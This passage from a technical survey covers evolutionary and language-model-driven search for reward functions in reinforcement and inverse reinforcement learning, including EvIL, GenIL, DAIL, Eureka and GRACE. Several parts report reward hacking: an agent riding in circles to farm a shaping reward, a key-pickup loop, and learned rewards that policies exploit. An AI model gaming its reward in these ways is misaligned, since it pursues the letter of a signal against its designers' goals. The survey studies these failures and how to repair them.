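In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't add to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Of the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best thirst penalty was 0.04, and agents with much stronger incentives to drink ate too little. An evolved reward can therefore be excellent for training a particular learner without accurately describing the designers' goal.

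In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) replaced the exhaustive grid search with genetic programming, which evolves programs. Given the same two inputs, hunger and thirst, it found a better reward than the grid search had, because it wasn't limited to the grid's values. Adding two or four irrelevant inputs slowed it only slightly. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) also reports that evolved rewards helped agents learn better than the natural task reward did.

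A known fitness function can also select a reward from which an agent learns nothing. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, divided the screen of the video game Pong into three regions and assigned each a reward of 0 or 1, which the agent received when the ball was there. They scored the eight possible rewards by how well they trained agents to win, to lose or to keep the ball in play. For losing, the surviving reward was zero in every region, which works because an agent that learns nothing loses at Pong anyway.

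In IRL, nobody can compute $F$ because the demonstrator's goal is unknown. Fitness has to come from the demonstrations instead, by measuring how closely the agent's behaviour resembles the demonstrator's. A task score favours any reward that trains a more successful agent, including one that outperforms every demonstrator, whereas resemblance is highest when the agent also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. Measuring resemblance also can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour, however large the population is.

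### Evolving networks that evaluate states

Budhraja and Oates (2016), in *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstration-based fitness to evolve neural networks. They relied on an existing method called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves a network's structure along with its weights. Their system, NEAT-IRL, works as follows:

1. Start with 50 small networks. Each takes a state's features as inputs, connected directly to a single output, which estimates the state's value.
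2. For each network, evaluate all the states and derive a policy that heads for the most valuable neighbouring state.
3. Compare this policy with the expert's recorded actions. Add 1 for each matching action, subtract 1 for each move in the opposite direction, and add nothing for other mistakes. The total is the network's fitness.
4. Produce the next generation from the fitter networks, sometimes adding a connection or inserting a neuron into an existing one.
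5. Stop when a network matches every recorded action, or after 50 generations.

The networks estimate values, which include future rewards. Budhraja and Oates chose values because they change more smoothly between neighbouring states and give a policy in one step, without separate planning. Someone who knows the dynamics can work out the rewards by subtracting the discounted value of the best next step from a state's value, much as ValueWalk does with action-values.

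In the two-room world, a network that outputs 9 for A and 10 for B implies rewards of 0 and 1. One that outputs 0 and 100 implies rewards of −90 and 10. Both networks match the expert perfectly, so the search stops at whichever it finds first. Budhraja and Oates also acknowledge that values transfer to other environments less well than rewards do.

They tested the system on 16-by-16 grids with a random reward in every cell. The learner saw one to eight demonstrations of four steps each, so it saw the expert's action in at most 32 of the 256 cells. The test measured how often the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. Random guessing among the five actions would be wrong 80% of the time.

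One baseline, GPIRL, models the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method for fitting smooth functions. The other, BNP-FIRL, builds its own features from logical combinations of simple ones and averages many estimates of the reward. NEAT-IRL took the longest in all four experimental settings and improved more slowly than the others as demonstrations were added. Budhraja and Oates report that it outperformed GPIRL in one setting, where 30% of moves were random and the problems belonged to a special class with linear planning equations. BNP-FIRL did better than both. NEAT-IRL's population size and number of generations were arbitrary and well below the software's defaults of 150 and 200, so better choices might have improved its results.

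Their second system was more successful. It keeps BNP-FIRL but replaces the final averaging with an evolved network that combines the successive reward estimates for a state into one. The table gives the error rates on 4-by-4 grids, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Number of goals | Averaging | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 25.5% |
| 2 | 32.9% | 33.9% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 46.7% |

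With two goals, the difference could easily be due to chance. On a 16-by-16 grid with a goal in each corner, the evolved network was wrong 26.7% of the time, while averaging was wrong 30.7% of the time. The extra step added no noticeable running time. On randomly generated problems, the two methods did about equally well overall.

These results suggest that a nonlinear combination of estimates helps when there are several goals. They don't show that evolution is a good way to find one, because Budhraja and Oates didn't train a similar network with gradients or compare their method with existing IRL methods that used gradient-trained deep networks. The two argued that evolution has an advantage because it chooses the network's structure as well as its weights, but they didn't compare evolved structures with a fixed one.

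### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The other early system, GenIL, builds on a method for outperforming imperfect demonstrators. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start with several demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a neural network to give each state a reward $\hat r(s)$ such that better demonstrations have higher totals. If $G_i$ is the total reward of demonstration $i$, T-REX minimises

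$$\sum_{(i,j)} \log\big(1 + e^{\,G_i - G_j}\big)$$

over all pairs in which demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$. Each term is the negative log probability of the correct ranking under the noisy-comparison model from an earlier section. A reward of zero everywhere gives each ranking a probability of only one half, so any reward that predicts the rankings better than chance is preferable. To get more training examples, T-REX compares thousands of short clips cut from the demonstrations and assumes that each clip inherits the rank of its source.

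A policy trained on the learned reward can then outperform the best demonstration. If the better players of Breakout cleared more bricks, for example, the reward may keep rising as the agent clears more than any of them did. With 12 ranked demonstrations per game, T-REX beat the best one in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best demonstration, but in Hero it scored zero. In tests on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairwise rankings. *TROFI* (2025) uses the same loss to learn from a fixed dataset.

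The drawback is that somebody has to rank the demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed this step with a method called D-REX. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. They also showed why rankings are valuable. Ten random comparisons would eliminate about 99.9% of the possible weights in a reward with known features, although comparisons aren't random in practice.

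### GenIL

Zheng, Zhou and Chen (2023), in *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation*, generate ranked recordings with a genetic algorithm instead. GenIL starts with just two recordings, one good and one bad, and labels every step with the rank of the recording it came from. It then creates new recordings:

1. Crossover splices together short pieces of two parents, each fewer than ten steps long.
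2. Mutation replaces occasional states with others from the pool of visited states and gives them random ranks.
3. The new recording's rank is the average over its steps. If the average falls within a chosen interval, the recording joins the dataset and can become a parent.
4. After 12 new recordings, T-REX learns a reward from the whole set, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on it.

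The genetic stage evolves recordings, not rewards or policies. Its selection rule is meant to produce recordings of varying quality, so it doesn't favour better ones. The stage takes little compute because it trains no policies and needs no new interaction with the environment.

Zheng and colleagues gave all the methods the same two recordings, one from early and one from late in a reinforcement learning agent's training. The table shows average scores over 20 trials, with standard deviations for GenIL and T-REX.

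| Task | GenIL | T-REX | D-REX | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,766 ± 384 | 1,397 ± 409 | 378 | −364 |
| Hopper | 1,693 ± 657 | 1,342 ± 474 | 482 | 801 |
| Beam Rider | 928 ± 647 | 825 ± 265 | 844 | 477 |
| Breakout | 17.5 ± 6.3 | 14.1 ± 5.9 | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| Space Invaders | 478 ± 193 | 364 ± 151 | 299 | 127 |

GenIL had the highest average on every task, 12–31% above T-REX. If the trials were independent, its lead over T-REX is about three standard errors in HalfCheetah, roughly two in Hopper, Breakout and Space Invaders, and less than one in Beam Rider. D-REX did poorly because two recordings were too few to train a good clone.

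Because GenIL and T-REX share data and loss, this comparison isolates the effect of adding the artificial recordings. However, those recordings contain no new evidence about the task. T-REX adds up rewards state by state, so the total for a spliced recording is the sum of its pieces' rewards. If every piece of the good recording scores higher than the piece of the bad one it replaces, recordings with more good pieces tend to rank higher automatically. The extra rankings mainly discourage the network from basing its reward on a few distinctive states. That could explain why GenIL's predictions for unseen runs were more consistent, but the rankings also build in the assumption that the good player was better at every stage. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that giving every step of a recording the same rank "may not make much sense".

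The experiments also don't show whether the genetic algorithm matters. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare it with a simpler program that splices the two recordings in fixed proportions, without mutation or repeated generations, and labels the results accordingly. They did vary the length of the spliced pieces. This had little effect on the best performance but a large effect on consistency, because long pieces blurred the differences between ranks and very short ones broke up the natural sequence of states.

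Adding real demonstrations may help much more than adding artificial ones. With 12 ranked recordings, the original T-REX experiments reached 3,336 in Beam Rider and 1,033 in Space Invaders, far above GenIL's scores. The comparison is only rough, because the two teams differed in training and in how they reported their results.

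## Evolving shaping terms and reward-assignment rules

GenIL uses evolution only before it learns a reward. Two later systems use it when training a policy from a reward. *EvIL* evolves a shaping term that helps new policies learn faster from a recovered reward, and Chirra and colleagues evolve the formula that turns a discriminator's output into a reward. Both systems score each candidate by training a policy with it, which takes far more computation than GenIL's splicing.

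### Rewards that can't train a new policy

Researchers usually judge methods like GAIL by the policy that learned alongside the reward. A stricter test is to freeze the final reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. In *EvIL*, Silvia Sapora and colleagues ran this test on simulated walking robots, with 100 expert trajectories per task. Even in the environment where the reward was learned, new policies for the four-legged Ant ended with a negative score on the true reward, and those for Hopper, Walker and Humanoid levelled off at a suboptimal score.

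Older methods are less exposed to this problem. Maximum entropy IRL replans from scratch after each change to the reward, which repeatedly tests what behavior the reward leads to. GAIL instead improves its existing policy a little in each round, so its discriminator only has to guide that policy from its current level of skill. Late in training, the policy rarely falls over, so the discriminator is trained on few examples of falling. It may then lose what it learned about those states, where a new policy spends most of its early training.

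In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues had already found the same failure in rewards learned from people's preferences. Its severity depended on the reward model's design and on which trajectories were in the dataset. The length of retraining can matter too. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), repaired rewards mostly worked for new policies, but performance on a glucose-monitoring task deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

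*IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward used to fine-tune a language model, then trains a copy of the model as it was before fine-tuning on the reconstructed reward. These copies achieved 96–99% of the fine-tuned models' improvement on the true reward.

### Repairing the reward

Sapora and colleagues made three main changes to the GAIL-like method and called the result IRL++:

- **A data buffer.** The discriminator trains on behaviour from every past version of the policy instead of only the latest, so it keeps seeing early mistakes.
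- **Ensembles.** Five policies learn in parallel, each supplying data to its own discriminator, and the reward is the average of the five outputs. A discriminator may give a far too high reward to a state its policy never visited, and averaging reduces the effect of such errors.
- **Policy resets.** The program occasionally replaces a policy with a new, untrained one. Resets become rarer as training goes on, so the policies still have time to reach the expert's level.

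The table gives the correlation between the recovered and true rewards in Sapora and colleagues' tests of these changes.

| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Standard method with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Standard method with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| All repairs except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

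Resets made the largest difference, and with five policies they did nearly as well alone as all the repairs together. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the problem wasn't simply that the original network was too small. These correlations are only a rough guide, because shaping can change them without changing which policies are best. Retraining gave more direct evidence. New policies trained on the repaired rewards did much better, although they still learned slowly in Walker and Ant.

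### Why the IRL loss can't choose the shaping

A reward can lead to the right policy and still be hard to learn from. The IRL game described earlier can't fix this, because it scores a reward only by how far the expert's return exceeds the learner's. Potential-based shaping changes both returns by the same amount, so the score stays the same.

The table shows three versions of the reward in the two-room world, where B is the better room. The last column shows how much more reward the expert collects, starting from A, than a learner that never leaves A.

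| Potentials | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Φ(A) = 10, Φ(B) = 0 | −1 | −10 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 9 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead chooses wrongly in both rooms under the second version and correctly in both under the third. The IRL loss is the same for all three versions.

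The potentials in the third version are the optimal values of the two rooms, so the agent doesn't have to plan ahead, because the best action always has the highest immediate reward. In a large environment, however, nobody knows the optimal value of every state. The expert's critic, the network that estimated state values while the expert was training, could be used instead, but it is probably accurate only in states the expert visits, and a beginner needs the most help in other states. Sapora and colleagues therefore searched directly for potentials that make training fast.

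### A gradient from random perturbations

They used evolution strategies, in the form developed by Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. The method adds random noise to a set of parameters $\theta$, scores each noisy copy with a fitness function $F$, and moves $\theta$ towards the copies that score well. If $\varepsilon$ is a vector of standard normal noise and $\sigma$ sets its size, then

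$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

With $n$ noisy copies and a step size $\alpha$, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Each copy shifts $\theta$ in the direction of its own noise, in proportion to its fitness. If all copies score the same, the shifts cancel out on average. The formula doesn't require the derivative of $F$, so $F$ can be the result of an entire training run.

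The previous section's room rewards show how this helps when the fitness is flat. Let $\theta$ be the gap $R(B)-R(A)$. The fitness jumps from 0 to 2 at $\theta = 0$. At a gap of −1 the ordinary derivative is zero, but with $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the noisy copies have a positive gap and score 2. These copies all have $\varepsilon$ above 1, so the formula gives a gradient of about 0.48, and the update increases the gap. Salimans and colleagues compare the method to blurring the fitness function, because the average fitness of nearby parameters changes smoothly even where the fitness itself jumps.

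The method is easy to run on many machines. Workers that share their random seeds can reconstruct each other's noise, so each needs to send only its score, a single number. Salimans and colleagues used 1,440 workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under 10 minutes. But the estimate can be inefficient because each copy measures the slope in only one random direction. In the worst case, the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of parameters, although Salimans and colleagues argue that the problem's underlying difficulty matters more.

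### Evolving the potential

In *EvIL*, $\theta$ holds the weights of a small neural network that gives each state its potential. After IRL++ has recovered a reward, the search repeats these steps:

1. Make 64 noisy copies of the potential network.
2. For each copy, train a new policy on the recovered reward plus the shaping term, and record the policy's return after every update.
3. Use the area under this learning curve as the copy's fitness.
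4. Update the potential network with the evolution-strategies formula.

The area is larger when a policy improves earlier. If a policy scores 0 for the first 20 of 100 updates and 10 from then on, its area is 800. A policy that takes 80 updates to reach the same score has an area of 200.

*EvIL* uses an undiscounted shaping term, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, and treats the last step of each episode as a return to the starting state. The shaping terms therefore sum to zero over every episode, so a potential can't raise its fitness merely by adding reward. Other kinds of shaping lack this protection. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist got extra reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles to collect it repeatedly. The paper also notes that the standard guarantee covers only potentials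 that stay fixed during learning. *EvIL* meets this condition because its potential changes only between training runs.

Sapora and colleagues ran the search for 300 generations, although their list of settings gives 600. Even 300 generations require 19,200 training runs. To save time, they optimised the shaping for only part of each run, such as the first 20% of training in Hopper and Walker.

The fitness depends on the recovered reward because the true reward is unknown. If the recovered reward is wrong, evolution helps new policies learn the wrong behaviour faster. A more ambitious early version of *EvIL*, presented at a workshop in 2023, used evolution strategies to optimise the reward and the dynamics themselves.

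### Results on walking robots

Sapora and colleagues first tried the search with the true reward. The evolved potentials consistently sped up learning and matched or outperformed the expert's critic. On a small grid, where they could calculate the optimal values exactly, the search recovered those values.

They then added evolved shaping to the rewards from IRL++. The table compares the results, which come from five training runs per method.

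| Task | Standard reward, retrained | IRL++ with evolved shaping | IRL++ with expert's critic as shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Levels off at a suboptimal score | Matches or exceeds the expert | Hinders training |
| Walker | Levels off at a suboptimal score | Better than without shaping | Hinders training |
| Humanoid | Levels off at a suboptimal score | Matches or exceeds the expert | Hinders training |
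| Ant | Negative score | Thousands of points above the standard reward | Helps training |

The critic did poorly on three tasks, possibly because its values are unreliable in the states a beginner visits. It also had an unfair advantage, since a real demonstrator wouldn't come with a critic.

Two further experiments tested whether the rewards and potentials transfer to new conditions in Hopper, Walker and Ant. The first replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones. The second changed the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges, using ten random variations of each robot. *EvIL* did best in both, followed by IRL++ without shaping and then behaviour cloning, which did especially badly with the altered bodies.

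The comparison with IRL++ is the more informative one about shaping. IRL++ and the method with evolved shaping retrained on the same recovered reward, so the evolved potential must have remained useful when the dynamics changed. The comparison with cloning reveals little about shaping because the clone, unlike the other two methods, had no chance to practise in the new environment.

### When the search is worth its cost

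The search trains thousands of policies so that one later policy can train faster. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that on a real robot, this would probably take more training than it saves. The search makes sense when a reasonably accurate simulator takes little compute to run and practice in the real world is slow or dangerous. They also suggest running the search inside a learned model of the environment, as HyPER does for ordinary IRL, but they didn't test this.

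Some ways of finding a shaping term take less computation. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a GAIL policy that played a simulated table game badly even though training was numerically stable. The researchers examined the discriminator and found that its output fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball. The expert's reward included a shaping term for staying close to the ball, so a discriminator that fails as a reward may still suggest a good shaping term. In *GRACE*, some recovered rewards failed because of poor shaping, and asking a language model to add shaping terms greatly improved learning speed and final performance.

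Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, avoid training policies during reward learning. They start with a diffusion policy, a form of behaviour cloning that turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. The corrections show which small changes make an action more like the expert's. For a maximum-entropy expert, the same changes also raise the soft action-value. Following them gives the action-values in each state up to an unknown constant. Shaping uses the same freedom to shift all of a state's action-values by a constant.

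The method sets these constants to keep rewards small along recorded transitions and to make the value zero in states where the task has ended. It then computes the rewards from the values. Leaving out the choice of constants made the results worse on every task.

Chen and colleagues report that the method usually ran two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative. Its rewards had an average rank correlation of 0.85 with the true ones over six tasks, compared with 0.74 for AIRL. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards in the maze and kitchen tasks, and the results were usually the best or close to it. However, small rewards aren't necessarily the easiest to learn from, and only *EvIL* optimises for learning speed.

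### From a discriminator's output to a reward

Chirra and colleagues instead study how adversarial imitation assigns rewards, which affects the policy during imitation. They split each round into two steps. The first estimates the density ratio $\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a)/\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$, which compares how often the expert and the learner take an action in a state. The second converts this ratio into a reward with a fixed formula, the reward-assignment function.

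The discriminator supplies the ratio. If $D$ is the probability it gives to the expert, and it is as accurate as possible, then

$$x = \log\frac{D(s,a)}{1-D(s,a)} = \log\frac{\rho^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho^{\pi}(s,a)}.$$

At $x=0$ the learner takes the action as often as the expert. At $x=2$ the expert takes it about 7.4 times as often as the learner, and at $x=-2$ the learner takes it about 7.4 times as often as the expert. The table gives four human-designed formulas. FAIRL is a variant of AIRL that Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) introduced in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*.

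| Method | Reward | At $x=-2$ | At $x=0$ | At $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $\text{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| AIRL | $x$ | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| FAIRL | $-x\,e^x$ | 0.27 | 0 | −14.8 |
| GAIL-heuristic | $-\text{softplus}(-x)=\log D$ | −2.13 | −0.69 | −0.13 |

Each of the first three formulas reduces a different measure of the mismatch between the learner and the expert. AIRL uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which mainly penalises the learner for doing things the expert rarely does. FAIRL uses the forward KL divergence, which mainly penalises the learner for missing things the expert often does. GAIL uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the learner and the expert symmetrically. In theory, all three lead to perfect imitation if the discriminator is always optimal.

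The route there can be very different. In the first round of the two-room example, the demonstrator stays in B 3.24 times as often as the random learner does, so $x$ is 1.18. GAIL gives this action a reward of 1.44 and AIRL gives it 1.18, but FAIRL gives it −3.81. FAIRL gives its highest reward in that round to leaving B, which the learner already does more often than the demonstrator. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that FAIRL makes the learner first spread out beyond the expert's behaviour and then narrow its own to match.

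The sign of the reward also matters when an agent can end an episode early. Under AIRL or GAIL-heuristic, a learner that is still bad at the task gets mostly negative rewards, so it can get a higher total reward by losing quickly. Chirra and colleagues think this explains why both methods did poorly on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Both methods did better on simulated robots, where every episode had a fixed length.

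### Searching for a better formula

Chirra and colleagues searched for a formula that works well in practice, without requiring it to come from a known measure of mismatch. Their search used one game, the MinAtar version of Space Invaders, with ten expert demonstrations. It started with the four formulas in the table, written as short Python functions. Each generation had three steps:

1. Pick 20 random pairs of formulas. Give each pair and its scores to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for one new formula that should do better than both.
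2. Use each new formula to train policies by adversarial imitation, and measure how far their behaviour is from the expert's.
3. Keep the ten best formulas, old or new.

The fitness in the second step is the Wasserstein distance between the learner's recorded states and actions and the expert's. It measures the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Calculating it doesn't require the game's true score.

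Ten generations produced 200 candidates in about three hours. The best was

$$r(x) = 0.5\cdot\text{sigmoid}(x)\cdot(\tanh(x)+1), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Chirra and colleagues call imitation with this formula Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning (DAIL). Its reward rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, whereas GAIL's keeps growing as $x$ increases. At $x=-2$, 0 and 2, DAIL's reward is 0.002, 0.25 and 0.86, compared with 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 for GAIL. An action that the learner greatly overuses ($x=-2$) therefore earns less than 1% of the reward for a perfect match ($x=0$) under DAIL, but 18% under GAIL.

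The language model made the search efficient. With the same budget of 200 training runs, evolution strategies produced an irregular formula that scored 0.73 on the search game, compared with 0.90 for DAIL, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. DAIL also did better on five of seven other tasks, though it scored much lower on Asterix (0.66 compared with 1.27). But 200 runs is a very small budget for evolution strategies, and *EvIL* used almost a hundred times as many.

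### How well the discovered formula works

On the search game, Chirra and colleagues report a 20% reduction in the distance to the expert and a 12.5% higher score than GAIL, the best of the original formulas. The 20% figure may be too high. The marks on the distance axis in their graph of the search stop at 0.92 of GAIL's distance, which suggests a reduction closer to 8%.

The formula also worked on tasks not used in the search. On the two other MinAtar games, it beat all four original formulas on every overall measure. On five simulated robots, it had the highest average score but a slightly lower median than AIRL. It also beat GAIL on Space Invaders when A2C replaced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the search.

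Chirra and colleagues also tested a less familiar reward, the square root of the density ratio minus 1, which is derived from the squared Hellinger distance. It did about as well as DAIL on the five robots, with an average score of 1.02 compared with DAIL's 1.00. On the MinAtar games it scored about zero, perhaps because it too gives negative rewards to a learner that is still doing badly. DAIL's advantage over formulas that people could derive is therefore clearest in games that can end early.

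The result also depends on how the discriminator trains. The table gives average scores on three MinAtar games, including the search game, under five settings. All but the first add regularisation, which is meant to make training more stable.

| Regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
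| Gradient penalty (used in the search) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

GAIL did better than DAIL in two of the five settings. Its lead without regularisation is within the margin of error, but its lead with an entropy bonus is not. DAIL's best score across the settings was still higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.85 for GAIL.

### Why it might work

Bounded rewards may help DAIL train more stably, as Chirra and colleagues suggest, but they can't be the whole explanation. DAIL's formula is the product of two simpler S-shaped curves, $\text{sigmoid}(x)$ and $0.5\,(\tanh(x)+1)$, which are also bounded between 0 and 1. Each did worse than the product when used alone on the search game. Squashing a reward can also hurt performance. When *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) applied a sigmoid to the true reward in several control tasks, the average score of a standard reinforcement learning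 algorithm fell from 96 to 62.

Their other explanation fits the evidence better. During training, most of the learner's actions had an $x$ between −1 and 0, but a tail reached down to about −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour. DAIL gives almost no reward in that tail but still distinguishes between moderately good actions. At $x=-1.8$, it gives 1.5% of the reward it would give for a perfect match, compared with 5% for the tanh curve alone and 28% for the sigmoid alone. The less reward a formula gives there, the better it performed. A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas with similar shapes, and a search on the game Breakout found DAIL's formula again, apart from a factor of two.

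The formula has no theoretical guarantee, because it doesn't correspond to a valid measure of mismatch. It also stays the same throughout training, and Chirra and colleagues suggest evolving formulas that adapt as the learner improves. The closest work from 2026 applies a similar search to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to evolve five components of a learning algorithm together, and improved the average return in all 26 task-algorithm combinations tested.

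Chirra and colleagues contrast DAIL with IRL and describe their aim as the narrower one of training good imitators. DAIL does not try to infer what the expert wanted. Once the learner matches the expert, $x$ is zero everywhere and every action earns 0.25, so a new policy trained on that final reward would learn nothing. The same is true of the reward from a perfect GAIL discriminator.

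## Recovering rewards as program code

DAIL's formula is one line of Python that turns a discriminator's output into a reward. Other systems search for the whole reward function, written as a program that reads a state and returns a number. A person can read such a program, change one line and run it on invented test cases. A neural network is much harder to read or edit because its output depends on thousands or millions of weights. Code also suits rewards because, as *GRACE* points out, a goal is often far simpler to write down than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, checking whether an agent is facing a red ball takes a line or two, while finding the ball in a maze takes a planner or a trained policy.

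*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) describes a task in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Suppose the program gives 2 for picking up the key and −1 for dropping it. The agent then gains 1 every time it picks up the key and drops it again, so it may never unlock the door. An engineer who can read the program can rule this out by requiring the penalty to be at least as large as the reward.

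Gradients can't guide most of the search for a reward program, because no line of code is halfway between one that tests whether the agent is facing the ball and one that tests whether it is holding the ball. Zhou and Li avoided much of this difficulty by having an engineer write the program and leave gaps for the numbers. Their method samples values for the gaps, subject to the engineer's conditions, and looks for a reward under which the best behaviour is one that a discriminator can't distinguish from the demonstrations. The engineer still has to decide which events matter.

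### Language models as a source of mutations

Evolutionary search can change the structure of a program too, but random edits to Python code usually break it. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) builds on FunSearch, which addresses this problem by having a language model read existing programs and write a new variant. A separate evaluation function then runs and scores the variant. The model's mistakes do little harm because broken programs are rejected. Memery and Subr used this method to evolve programs that detect events such as collisions in physics simulations. A language model then uses these detectors to write reward programs for goals that people state in plain English.

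Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, applied the same idea to rewards for simulated robots. Eureka gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the environment's source code, then repeats three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs.
2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each program that runs, and a task score supplied with the benchmark measures how well the policy does.
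3. GPT-4 receives the best program, along with a record of how each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.

With 16 programs per round, five rounds and five restarts produce 400 candidates per task. The record of separate terms helps because a single score doesn't show which part of a program is at fault. Removing this record lowered the average score across nine of the tasks by 28.6%. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 first attempts.

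Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. Most correlated only weakly with the human rewards, and a few that correlated negatively still trained much better policies. Success at training is therefore poor evidence that a reward resembles the one its designers had in mind. The task score can also miss what people care about. In one experiment, a person described in words how a simulated humanoid's running should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The new runner was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred it.

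Eureka can't do inverse reinforcement learning, because it needs a task description and a true score for every policy. Two similar systems have the same requirements. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves reward code for robot navigation from a task specification and performance metrics. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, evolve the reward together with a second program that decides what the agent observes. On their two harder grid tasks, evolving both programs led to success rates of 99% and 85%, compared with 19% and 1% for evolving the reward alone. A policy can therefore fail because of what the agent observes, even if the reward is adequate.

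### How GRACE uses demonstrations

GRACE replaces the task score with a comparison between expert behaviour and other behaviour. Silvia Sapora, who also led the work on *EvIL*, developed it with colleagues at Apple. *GRACE* describes the following procedure:

1. **Write the first programs.** A language model studies trajectories from the expert and from a random policy, and writes a set of reward functions. It can also pick out the expert states that complete the task, in which case the expert's other states join the random ones as negative examples.
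2. **Score each program** by how well it separates the expert's states from the negative examples.
3. **Choose parents at random**, favouring programs with higher scores.
4. **Mutate them.** The language model receives a parent's code, some states it misjudged and the rewards it gave them, and writes a corrected version.
5. **Keep the best programs**, old or new, and return to step 2. The standard settings are a population of 20 and 100 generations.
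6. **Train a policy** on the best program for a limited number of steps. Add its trajectories to the negative examples and start the search again.

The score in step 2 is AIRL's discriminator objective:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))].$$

Here $S_e$ is the set of expert states, $S_n$ is the set of negative examples, and $D_r$ is AIRL's discriminator, which now combines the program's reward with the policy's action probability. The score is always below zero, and it approaches zero when the expert states get high rewards and the negative examples get low ones. The probability of choosing a program as a parent is proportional to $\exp f(r)$.

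Computing this score only requires running the program on stored states, so unlike Eureka and *EvIL*, GRACE doesn't have to train a policy for every candidate. The language model uses most of the search's compute. The simulated robot tasks needed about 2,000 calls each, consistent with 20 new programs in each of 100 generations.

Step 6 is meant to find loopholes in the reward program. If a program rewards the agent for standing near a ball, the trained agent will stand there, and those states become negative examples. However, the states a successful policy reaches also become negative examples, even though they look just like the expert's. The researchers repeated this step ten times in the robot experiments and changed the reward only if it scored badly on the new data. They left the step out of their other two sets of experiments.

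Sometimes a program separates the states well but trains a poor policy. The researchers then show the language model complete expert trajectories with the reward at every step, and ask it to rewrite the program so that the reward rises steadily along them. Unlike potential-based shaping, this rewrite can change which behaviour is best.

### Tracing one mutation

Suppose the expert's task is to walk up to a red ball and face it. The language model's first attempt might look like this:

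```python
def reward(state):
    near = distance(state.agent, state.red_ball) <= 1
    return 2.0 if near else -2.0
```

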